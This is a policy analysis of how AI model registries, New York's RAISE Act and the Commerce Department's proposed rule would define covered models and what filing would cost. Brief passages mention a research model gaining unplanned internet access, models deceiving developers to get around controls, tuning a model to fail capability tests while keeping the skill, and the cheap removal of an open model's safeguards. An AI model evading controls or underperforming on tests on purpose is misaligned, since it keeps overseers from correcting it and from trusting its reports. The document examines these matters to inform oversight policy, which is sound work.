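| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 |
| Distillation and similar reuse | up to 10-fold | 10^25 |
| 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute | about 100-fold | 10^24 |
| 100,000 to 1 million times the normal inference compute (math and coding only) | 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold | 10^22 to 10^23 |

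The savings in the last two rows are less alarming than they look, because the developer has to use extra compute for every answer. A company with millions of users can't afford to use a thousand times the normal compute on each request, but someone who needs a single very good answer, such as a working attack on one piece of software, might find it worthwhile.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at math and coding, although it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The next small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects a few months later.

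Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This looks unworkable for a registry because the conversion rate differs from task to task, and a developer filing before release can't know how much computation a customer will use on a question. Asking developers for test results at several levels of inference compute would be more practical, since officials could see how quickly the scores rise.

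That would help only with registered models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) asks what governments could do about unregistered models when they are used. He finds that none of the training thresholds in the EU, the repealed American order and the UK's emerging rules account for inference. His claim that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 appears to rest on Pistillo and Villalobos, so it adds no independent evidence about the size of the gap.

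The new part of his paper classifies twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Companies already sell or run the basic technology for fifteen of them. One of the ideas more relevant to a registry is to make cloud providers identify their customers, as banks do. This is easier for training, where a few large customers rent thousands of chips for months, than for inference, which consists of huge numbers of small requests, often from other software. Inspecting those requests would also intrude on users' privacy.

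His readiness ratings assume a fairly cooperative company and a user with modest skills. None of the twenty is adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and a user who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in restrictions. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

### What counts as one model

A registration rule for models has to define when a developer has made a new one. Developers continually fine-tune, combine and extend their existing models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any legal definition can keep up. A strict definition would require a filing for every small adjustment. A looser one would have to list in advance which technical changes matter, and that list could easily be wrong. Dean Ball also writes Hyperdimensional, the newsletter skeptical of compute thresholds.

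The same difficulty affects the compute count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. They would also have to decide whether a much smaller successor must register if a registered model invented the design that lets it do the same job. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but object that each has several reasonable answers, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

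McKernon and colleagues avoid some of this by registering families of models and requiring a new full filing only when a version exceeds the earlier ones by about 20%. They would apply the same margin to scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, though they admitted that reliable tests did not yet exist.

As written, the proposal compares each version with the most capable version before it. A developer could release four versions, each 19% larger than the last, and double the size of its model without a second full filing. Officials could easily fix this by comparing each version with the last full filing.

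Improvements after pretraining are a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that these later stages accounted for 10% to 20% of total training compute in 2025, which adds 11% to 25% to the pretraining figure. A reasoning model built on a registered base model could therefore fall above or below the 20% threshold, even if it was far more capable than the base model. A distilled version would probably never reach the threshold because it is smaller than its teacher, so the developer would only have to list its name.

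Developers would also have a reason to put every new model into one family to reduce their paperwork. McKernon and colleagues respond that all models in a family would need the same security and the same open or closed status, and that any future rule that applied to one would apply to all. But their registry imposes no safety requirements, so most of this deterrent depends on laws that may never pass. Their proposal would also require a new family for any model released more than two years after the first registration, which would limit how long developers could keep adding models to a family.

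Even a perfect list of models would leave out some of what makes a product capable. Developers now add "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools, retain information from earlier work and divide a task among several copies of itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why a system of dozens or hundreds of small models should count as less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train. In another example, a company has a powerful agent without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model with that information. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is very dangerous alone. A registry could collect information about such combinations, but the 2024 proposal has developers describe models and families of models, with no separate entry for a system.

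### Models that the public never uses

The 2024 proposal requires registration only before public release, so a developer may train a model, test it and use it inside the company without filing anything. A company might use such a model to help build its successor or, in one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, to trade on financial markets.

This timing makes the distillation gap worse. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that a developer trains above the threshold, never sells, and distills into a smaller model below the threshold. Under a rule tied to public release, the developer would not have to register either model, even though it would own a frontier model and sell a product derived from it. They would cover the smaller model whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. This rule is sensible, but officials could enforce it only if they could find out about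 the teacher.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident illustrates the timing gap, because the 2024 proposal would have required no filing for an unreleased research model, however much compute it had used.

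Earlier registration would have helped somewhat, because officials might have known that the model existed, roughly how large it was and whom to call. But they would still have learned of the incident only if OpenAI had told them, since a registry entry describes a model and developers would update it only twice a year. To cover a case like this, the law would need to require both a filing at the start of training and separate reports of incidents.

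Some existing and former rules apply before a model is released. The repealed American order covered planned and ongoing training, and the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed under it would have covered the next six months. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or after it becomes clear that the model will meet it. According to a legal analysis that Ansari cites, the AI Act applies to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but he says it remains unclear how the Act's duties would work at the inference stage.

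New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in September, and even if it had been, whether OpenAI had to report the incident would have depended on the details. The Act covers a company once it begins training a frontier model, and it requires companies to report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covers certain kinds of physical or catastrophic harm, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Limited internet access would not qualify by itself. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's incident might have appeared in such a summary, possibly weeks after the pause had ended.

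*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would treat internal use as deployment, which would be clearly better than waiting for public release. But a rule triggered by internal use might miss a research model that no employee yet uses for ordinary work. OpenAI now requires one review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release, so it seems to regard research, staff use and release as separate stages. A short notice at the start of training, followed by a full filing once the developer has something to report, would cover all three.

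### Registering models by what they can do

A rule could require registration of any model with dangerous capabilities, instead of using a compute threshold. This would, in principle, catch a small distilled model or one that depends on heavy inference, but Guha and colleagues point out that nobody agrees how to measure such capabilities. They note one proposal that would have used test scores, including at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions exam. That SAT threshold would now cover almost any commercial chatbot.

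Any published test can also overstate or understate a model's ability. A model's training data may have included the questions, in which case its score overstates its ability and the developer registers unnecessarily. A developer that wants to avoid registration can adjust its model to fail the test while keeping the underlying skill. Even an accurate result may become outdated, since improvements made after release can raise a model above the registration threshold.

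Ball and Ramakrishnan add an objection that seems stronger than any of these. The government wants a registry because it doesn't know which models are dangerous, but a capability trigger works only after somebody has found out. The trigger also discourages developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since they have to register a model only if they find one. Developers do most of the relevant testing themselves, so this incentive could leave everyone, including the developers, knowing less about the models.

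Capability tests could still serve as an extra condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider covering any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, though they urge caution. The 2024 proposal similarly sets a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models shown to make certain harms easier. ARI wants the regulator to move eventually to a capability-based definition, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Better tests would make that more practical, but they would not identify a dangerous model that nobody has tested.

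### Registering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate developers than models. In their sample wording, the law covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They call the figure illustrative. They thought five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems in 2025.

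They think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because a model's safety depends on how its developer guards, monitors and changes it. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve drugs one at a time. But bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many banks according to the size of the firm.

A spending test avoids several of the gaps described above. It counts money spent on unreleased teacher models, reinforcement learning and scaffolding, and nobody has to decide whether a new version is a new model to determine who is covered. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in the models it is training, storing or using, and report separately when it makes a decision likely to increase capabilities or risk substantially. If a similar duty had applied to OpenAI in September,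 it would have covered the research model from the start, though whether OpenAI had to report the incident would still have depended on the duty's wording.

A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience treating related firms as one, for instance in banking and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. Their reply is fairly convincing. A more ordinary problem is deciding which of a large technology company's expenses count as advanced AI research. Accountants can probably settle that more easily than lawmakers can define a model, but there would be disputes.

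The more serious gap is that a small company could distill a rival's model, or fine-tune an open-weight one, for perhaps a thousandth of the $1 billion. If dangerous capabilities become that cheap, a spending threshold will miss the people who have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in defenses and possibly writing separate rules for firms behind the frontier. Their approach is much better at covering everything a large developer does than at identifying small developers with capable models.

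Lawmakers can also combine a company test with a model test, requiring developers to meet either both or just one. ARI would cover a developer only if it has started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both keeps the list short as computing gets cheaper, but a rich company that stays under the compute threshold through distillation is not covered. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough. That would cover the rich company, but also more developers overall.

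### What New York will collect

Under New York's RAISE Act, a "large frontier developer" must both have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law counts affiliated companies' revenue, which makes it harder to escape by splitting up a business. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

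The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the filing itself. From January, no such company may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has a current statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give:

- the company's name and every name it does business under;
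- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its major owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a private company, now or in the past five years, or 50% or more of a public one;
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer the state's inquiries.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The department will divide the full cost of administering the law among the large developers rather than charge a fixed fee. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any assessment it owes. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state might also be able to seek the Act's larger penalties, since these apply to failing to submit a required document.

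New York's filing duty begins with development, so the state avoids the worst of the timing gap for companies that work there. But its definition still depends on training compute. A company with billions in revenue does not have to file if it trains all its models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and neither does a well-funded laboratory that trains an enormous model but has little revenue. Omitting the laboratory seems odd in a law about catastrophic risk, and a spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would have covered it.

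Developers also don't have to include any information about their models in the filing, though the office may ask for more. They must publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers decide in their own safety frameworks what counts as substantial. They don't have to publish a report for a model they only use internally. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, so a buyer could check whether a supplier is on the list, but not whether a particular model is.

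## What registration costs, and whether small companies would pay it

New York asks large developers for little more than names, addresses and owners, which a company could probably put together in a few days. A registry that also collected technical facts about each model would take more work. Critics argue that the work would be about the same for a startup as for Google, so the startup would spend a much larger share of its budget on it. The main official estimate of that work comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 but that never took effect.

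### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for administering export controls, published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024). It applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone else located in the United States. They would have had to report if they did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

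- train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, build or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at its peak speed. Building one would take about 320,000 A100s, the chip Heim and Koessler use as their example. The cluster threshold would have covered companies that could train a frontier model but hadn't, including cloud companies that only rent out their machines.

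Each quarter, a covered company would have emailed the bureau a list of its relevant activities for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected both, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws. They could also cover other safety and national security matters. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. If it stopped all covered activity, it would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

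Sending the email would have taken very little time. Most of the work would have been answering the bureau's questions, and the rule didn't limit how many it could ask.

The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It thought that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If there were fifteen, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly a week's work for two people. If there were only five, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. The notice doesn't break the total down by task. The bureau had sent developers a mandatory one-time survey in January 2024, but it didn't report how long they took to answer.

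The proposal relied on the 2023 executive order and the Defense Production Act, a law about preparing industry for national defense, though critics disputed whether the Act authorized it. The order's repeal in January 2025 left the Act as the proposal's only legal basis. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page on a site that follows federal rulemaking, lists the 2024 proposal as the only document in the docket and shows no final rule. Companies therefore never filed quarterly reports under the rule, so there are no actual costs to compare with the estimate.

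### What the industry asked for

Three trade associations that represent technology companies, including potential filers, said in comments in October 2024 that the bureau's estimate was too low. They were the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). CCIA said that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work.

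None of the comments gave its own estimate. This is a serious weakness, especially in the Chamber's comment. The Chamber said it had surveyed its members, so it could have published a range without naming anyone. It did list the people who would have to contribute: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers who support them. Coordinating so many departments could plausibly take more than 83 hours a quarter, but the comments don't show how much more.

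The Chamber also misread the estimate slightly, treating 333 hours as the most the bureau expected any company to spend. That figure is the lowest average the bureau's numbers allow, reached only if all fifteen companies file. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how many companies would share the 5,000 hours.

The associations' requests were fairly modest, and none of the three asked the department to abandon the rule. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports twice a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions and a simple way to confirm that a previously reported model or cluster was still running. The bureau had promised something similar in its explanation of the rule, but the text of the rule was less clear. SIIA argued that the bureau might struggle to use all the information it was asking for, and should request only what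 national security required.

They were close to the registry's own advocates on timing, since McKernon and colleagues had also proposed updates twice a year. Halving the number of reports would cut the 333-hour burden by less than half, leaving more than about 167 hours, because each report would have to cover a longer period.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collected the few other figures. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. The highest estimate came from the head of a payments company, who told a trade publication that each company might spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The estimate appears to have counted the whole industry's 5,000 hours for each company, since dividing those sums by 5,000 gives $114 to $163 an hour, a normal range for professional work. If so, it is about fifteen times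 too high.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the work in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. None of these estimates came from measuring the work. He concludes that official estimates are systematically too low. For this rule, however, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official average and Grok's was only 14% above it, so his conclusion depends on Claude's.

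His better evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2018 it reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. These errors are a good reason to distrust the figure of 333 hours, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

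### The fixed-cost argument

A fixed cost stays about the same however large the company is. If a company spends 333 hours a year on its filings and an hour of staff time costs $150, the filings cost about $50,000 a year. That is 0.05% of a $100 million budget but 2.5% of a $2 million one, a share fifty times as large.

The $150 hourly rate is an assumption, close to the $148 that Rinehart gives as the market rate for a cybersecurity consultant. He also cites a California study that used an average of about $56 for in-house staff, and a market rate of $395 for some software engineers. The table shows how much the cost depends on the hours and rates chosen.

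| Hours a year | Cost per hour | Total | Share of a $100 million budget | Share of a $2 million budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 333 | $56 | $19,000 | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| 333 | $150 | $50,000 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 1,140 | $150 | $171,000 | 0.17% | 8.6% |
| 1,140 | $395 | $450,000 | 0.45% | 22.5% |

Even the cost in the last row would be minor for the larger company, but it could mean the smaller one has to do without two or three engineers. The critics' arithmetic is correct, and it would hold for almost any plausible estimate of the hours.

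The cost would probably not be completely fixed, though. A company with one model and twenty employees has less to describe than one with several models and data centers, and it doesn't have to coordinate the long list of departments in the Chamber's comment. But it may have no lawyer or compliance officer and have to hire consultants at higher rates. New filers also have to set up a system for collecting the information. The California study, which dealt with new privacy rules, assumed that a risk assessment would cost 15% to 30% as much in later years as in the first. AI filings might not get cheaper as quickly, because the models change every few months.

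### Whether a small company could cross the threshold

The $2 million company in the illustration couldn't afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. An A100 chip would need about 88 million hours to do this at its rated speed. Assuming the company could rent each chip for $1 an hour, the final training run alone would cost $88 million. The true cost would be higher, because chips don't run at full speed and developers also have to pay for staff and experiments. Newer chips do more work for the money, but even if they cut the cost to a fifth, the training run would cost nearly nine times the company's whole budget.

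The bureau reached the same conclusion. It defined a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue (less in some industries) and said that every company then over its thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company. A startup with little revenue might still exceed the thresholds if it had raised several hundred million dollars. But it would be small only in sales or staff, and could easily afford $50,000.

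SIIA worried about the burden on "emerging start-ups" that are eager to use AI. Most of them would have had nothing to report, because they don't train very large models or own very large clusters, which is what the rule covered. Similarly, companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

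More models will cross 10^26 operations over time, but small companies won't necessarily train them. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites an Epoch AI projection of about ten such models by 2026, while Kumar and Manning forecast 24 by the end of that year. Under either forecast, there would be fewer companies than models because large developers train several each.

Cheaper computing could eventually bring small companies over the registration threshold. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a training run that costs $88 million will cost $2 million after about eleven years. If newer chips have already cut the price to a fifth, it will take about six years. Even then, a company with an annual budget of $2 million would have to spend all of it on a single run.

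A lower threshold would have this effect much sooner. The next table compares the cost of the training run, at the same price of $1 per chip-hour, with $50,000 of paperwork.

| Threshold in operations | Cost of the computing | $50,000 as a share of that cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | $88 million | 0.06% |
| 10^25 | $8.8 million | 0.6% |
| 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.3 million | 1.5% |
| 10^23 | $88,000 | 57% |

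The third row shows the threshold officials would need after three years to keep up with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. If they lowered it that far, startups would have to register too, and the fixed-cost objection would be much stronger.

The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, and the 2024 registry proposal has a similar one. A small biotechnology company or a university laboratory could already afford to train a model that large. The Commerce Department left these models for a separate survey, so its finding that its proposed reporting rule would hardly affect small businesses didn't cover them. The department also defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions.

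If a biology laboratory had to answer the same questions as OpenAI, it might spend more than half as much on paperwork as on computing. This seems to be critics' strongest argument about small developers. But a government may especially want to know about such a laboratory's models, so exempting them would defeat much of the purpose of the lower threshold. A one-page form, with further questions only for models that raise concern, would make more sense.

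### Costs beyond filling in the form

Collecting facts and typing them into a form is probably the smallest part of the cost. Lawyers will also want to check the filing. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses a statement that was reasonable and in good faith. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so it makes sense to pay a lawyer for a few days to check a document that an engineer wrote in an afternoon. The Chamber counted legal work as part of the reporting burden, but it isn't clear how much of it the bureau included in its 5,000 hours.

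Tests that a company runs only to have something to report could cost much more. The Commerce rule asked for the results of relevant red-team tests but didn't require companies to run any. Even so, a company might not want to tell a national security agency that it had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists hired to check could easily need more than 333 hours.

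Critics can fairly count this testing as a cost of registration, but tests that find a real danger benefit both the company and the public. Testing is wasteful when a company chooses tests because they look good in a filing and learns nothing new from them. A registry that asked for a long list of standard test scores would encourage this, and SIIA warned that the popular tests were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change.

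If registration delayed a model's release, the delay would be the largest cost. For a company that expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year, each day of delay would postpone about $2.7 million in revenue, more than fifty times the $50,000 it might spend on filings in a year.

A true registration rule should cause very little delay, because the company doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commerce rule would have let a company keep training and selling its models while the bureau read its answers. The 2024 registry proposal would require a company to file before release, but the company could prepare the form during the months of training and testing. A delay becomes likely only if officials can treat a filing as incomplete and block the release until they are satisfied. The Commerce rule would have let the bureau demand revisions every 14 days until an answer was complete, which would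 have been annoying, but a model's release didn't depend on the outcome.

### Filing in several places

A company that sells its model everywhere may have to report to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The cost depends mostly on how similar their questions are. Suppose each filing took 333 hours on its own. If the questions had nothing in common, the company would spend 1,332 hours, or about $200,000 at $150 an hour. If 80% of the answers were the same, it would spend 333 hours on the first filing and about 67 on each of the others, for a total of about 533 hours, or $80,000.

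The American states are close to the cheaper case, because California and New York ask for the same facts about a critical safety incident: the date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that California shortens its 15-day deadline to 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. A company could write one report, meet New York's usual 72-hour deadline and send the same text to both states. It would still need to know which office takes the report and whether the two laws define the incident the same way.

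New York has also removed some of the differences between its law and California's. The first version of its law required a "safety and security protocol", which overlapped with California's frontier AI framework but was not identical to it, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. New York now requires a framework too, in which the company explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the changes may make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. New York's list of owners and contacts is an extra filing, but a short one. Illinois adds a more expensive requirement, independent audits of safety compliance, according to Chip Dispatch.

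The EU is harder to fit into a shared system. Its threshold is ten times lower, so a company may have to notify the European Commission about a model that no American state covers. In 2024, SIIA asked the Commerce Department to coordinate its questions with the code of practice that the EU was writing for developers of general-purpose AI. That duplication never arose because the American rule never took effect.

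Companies still have very little experience with these laws. California's law is less than a year old. New York's first filings are not due until January, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit only on November 17. There seem to be no public counts of the hours companies have spent complying with either law or with the EU's rules. The New York legislature, which has a reason to understate the burden of its own law, said the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If that is right, the laws add less work for them than for a new company that has to write its first framework.

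### What the proposed remedies would save

Advocates of registration have proposed several ways to reduce these costs, including asking developers only for information they already have. McKernon and colleagues would let developers report whichever tests they had run, and New York lets them meet its public reporting requirement with a system card, the document that many companies already publish to describe a new model. This removes most of the pressure to run tests for show and much of the work of writing reports. It does little to reduce legal review, because a lawyer still has to read a document that the company now publishes to satisfy the law.

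Another remedy is to exempt small companies, or to ask them for less. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York both apply some duties to every frontier developer and others only to large ones. In New York, a frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue doesn't have to file the ownership statement, publish a safety framework or send summaries of its internal risk assessments. It does have to report critical safety incidents. When it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a report with these facts:

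- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

An employee could write that in an afternoon. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt for their academic research.

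These exemptions remove nearly all of the fixed cost for small developers, but hardly any small developers benefit, because so few train models with 10^26 operations. An earlier version of the New York law exempted small developers more explicitly. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), it covered some smaller models derived from large ones, but only if the developer had spent at least $100 million on computing. That would have excluded the $2 million company even if it had made a very capable model by distillation.

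Exempting small companies would save them much more money if the registration threshold were lower. But officials would lower the threshold partly to find those companies, so lowering it would achieve little if they were exempt. A short form for small developers would preserve most of the savings and still let officials identify them.

Governments could also accept each other's filings. New York's law allows the new office to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The developer must declare that it will use this option and send the state a copy. This spares developers a duplicate report, but federal policy on frontier models is now voluntary, so they may have few federal reports to use. The clause doesn't cover reports filed in California or the EU.

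Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would save developers from sending the same document to several offices, but only if each state agreed to treat the shared copy as a filing under its own law. It wouldn't help when states ask different questions, and those differences make a second filing expensive. A common form would save more, and California and New York are already close to having one for incident reports.

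## Registration and openly released models

A registry that requires developers to guard a model, monitor it and keep its entry current is poorly suited to open-weight models, because their developers give up control of the copies on release. Others can modify a copy, rename it and pass it on without telling the developer. A company that keeps a model on its own servers, by contrast, knows where every copy is and can change or withdraw all of them at once.

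In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department asked who held a model's weights and how the company protected them. These questions don't suit open models, because anyone may hold a copy of public weights and the company can no longer protect them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" an open model, since many contributors work informally or in different countries. It feared that reporting duties would discourage these contributors from taking part. It asked the department to consider adjusting the duties for open models, but didn't say how. It also wanted a threshold based on performance, which would cover strong models trained with less compute. That could bring in more of the small open projects it wanted to protect.

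Few projects that use 10^26 FLOP would lack someone to register the model, because the computing alone costs tens of millions of dollars and somebody has to sign the contract for it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A law would have to specify which member of such a group files, but officials could easily find a member to contact.

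A model that volunteers train over the internet would be harder to register. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, suggested in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that gamers could do this with the graphics cards in their home computers. If 100,000 people each lent a card a tenth as fast as an A100, they would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and home internet connections would slow them down further. This seems a remote problem for a registry that covers only frontier models, but a real one if the threshold were much lower.

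### One model from release to a business user

A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China describes how an open model can be hard to trace once companies have adapted it, renamed it and built it into other products. One example is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

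Suppose American law had required registration, Moonshot's model was above the threshold, and Moonshot was willing to comply. Moonshot would file when it released the model. Officials could check some of the filing more easily than they could for a closed model, because they could download the weights and count the parameters. But Moonshot would have little to write about security or about monitoring after release. In its twice-yearly updates, it could confirm the facts about its own version but would often know nothing about anyone else's. The sensible solution is to treat the entry as a permanent record of what the developer published on a given day, and to require updates only if the developer finds an error or releases something new.

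Anysphere trains Moonshot's model further and sells the result as Composer 2. Moonshot can't register Composer 2, because it may not know that it exists. Anysphere can describe its own changes but may not know what data Moonshot used, so it could complete only part of the form. If the law ignored small modifications, as the 2024 proposal does within one developer's family of models, perhaps nobody would have to file. A short notice from Anysphere giving the new name, the base model and the kind of change would be much better than a full filing. It would have disclosed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model, which outsiders had to discover for themselves.

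At the last step, a software company subscribes to Cursor. Under the 2023 and 2024 proposals, it would have to check that the model is registered. If only Moonshot has filed, the company won't find Composer 2 in the registry. It could ask Anysphere for the name of the base model, but Anysphere may not want to answer if it has kept the name quiet.

Airbnb runs its own modified versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Because Airbnb both modifies the models and uses them in its business, it has no supplier to ask about registration. It would have to register its own versions or rely on Alibaba's filing.

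### Small changes that matter

Exempting small modifications reduces paperwork but misses some of the most important ones. Bot Mutiny reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused about 95% of harmful requests until somebody removed its safeguards for an estimated $4,400. It then refused only 3% to 6%. At $1 per chip-hour, $4,400 buys about 5 × 10^21 operations on A100 chips, or one twenty-thousandth of 10^26. No plausible rule based on added compute would require a filing for a change that small.

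Many people want these modified versions. In late October 2026, four of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's *Models* list, which was sorted by current popularity, had names indicating that somebody had removed their restrictions. One, a version of Qwen from a third-party account, was listed with 1.73 million downloads. A rule could require anyone who deliberately removes a registered model's safeguards to file a notice, whatever the removal costs. But people who remove safeguards to commit crimes won't file, and officials can already find the openly advertised versions with a search.

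### Users under a ban

Guha and colleagues found that registration proposals largely agree on banning the operation or use of unregistered models. Such a ban puts pressure mainly on the developer if the model is closed, but everyone who runs a copy of an open model is an operator. If Alibaba never registered Qwen, Airbnb would be breaking the law by using it in roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day. Airbnb couldn't fix this by registering Qwen itself, because it wouldn't know all the facts about the original training.

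Switching models also takes time. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in more than a trivial way. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one was part of a larger system and might take up to six months. A grace period would make the ban tolerable for a company like DoorDash, but it would be less help to a volunteer project with no money to rebuild its work on another model.

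The legal status of open projects would also depend on whether other developers kept their registrations current. If the developer of a base model went bankrupt and let its registration lapse, every project built on that model could immediately become illegal, even though the projects themselves had not changed. A permanent entry for each published version would prevent this. Lawmakers could also limit the ban to companies that sell or host covered models, which would exempt people who download one for study or private use. These two changes would largely answer the objection, but the second would also greatly weaken the ban, because many businesses run open models without buying them from anyone.

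### Three million models

The figure of more than 120,000 models that Guha and colleagues took from Hugging Face is far out of date. The site's counter showed 3,192,960 in late October 2026, about 27 times as many. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of that year, or about 2,500 new models a day, according to a Hugging Face report summarized by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). If officials spent ten minutes on each, the office would need more than 50 people reading filings for eight hours a day, including weekends.

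Hardly anyone uses most of these models. By the same figures, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 models, too many for a small office to examine closely.

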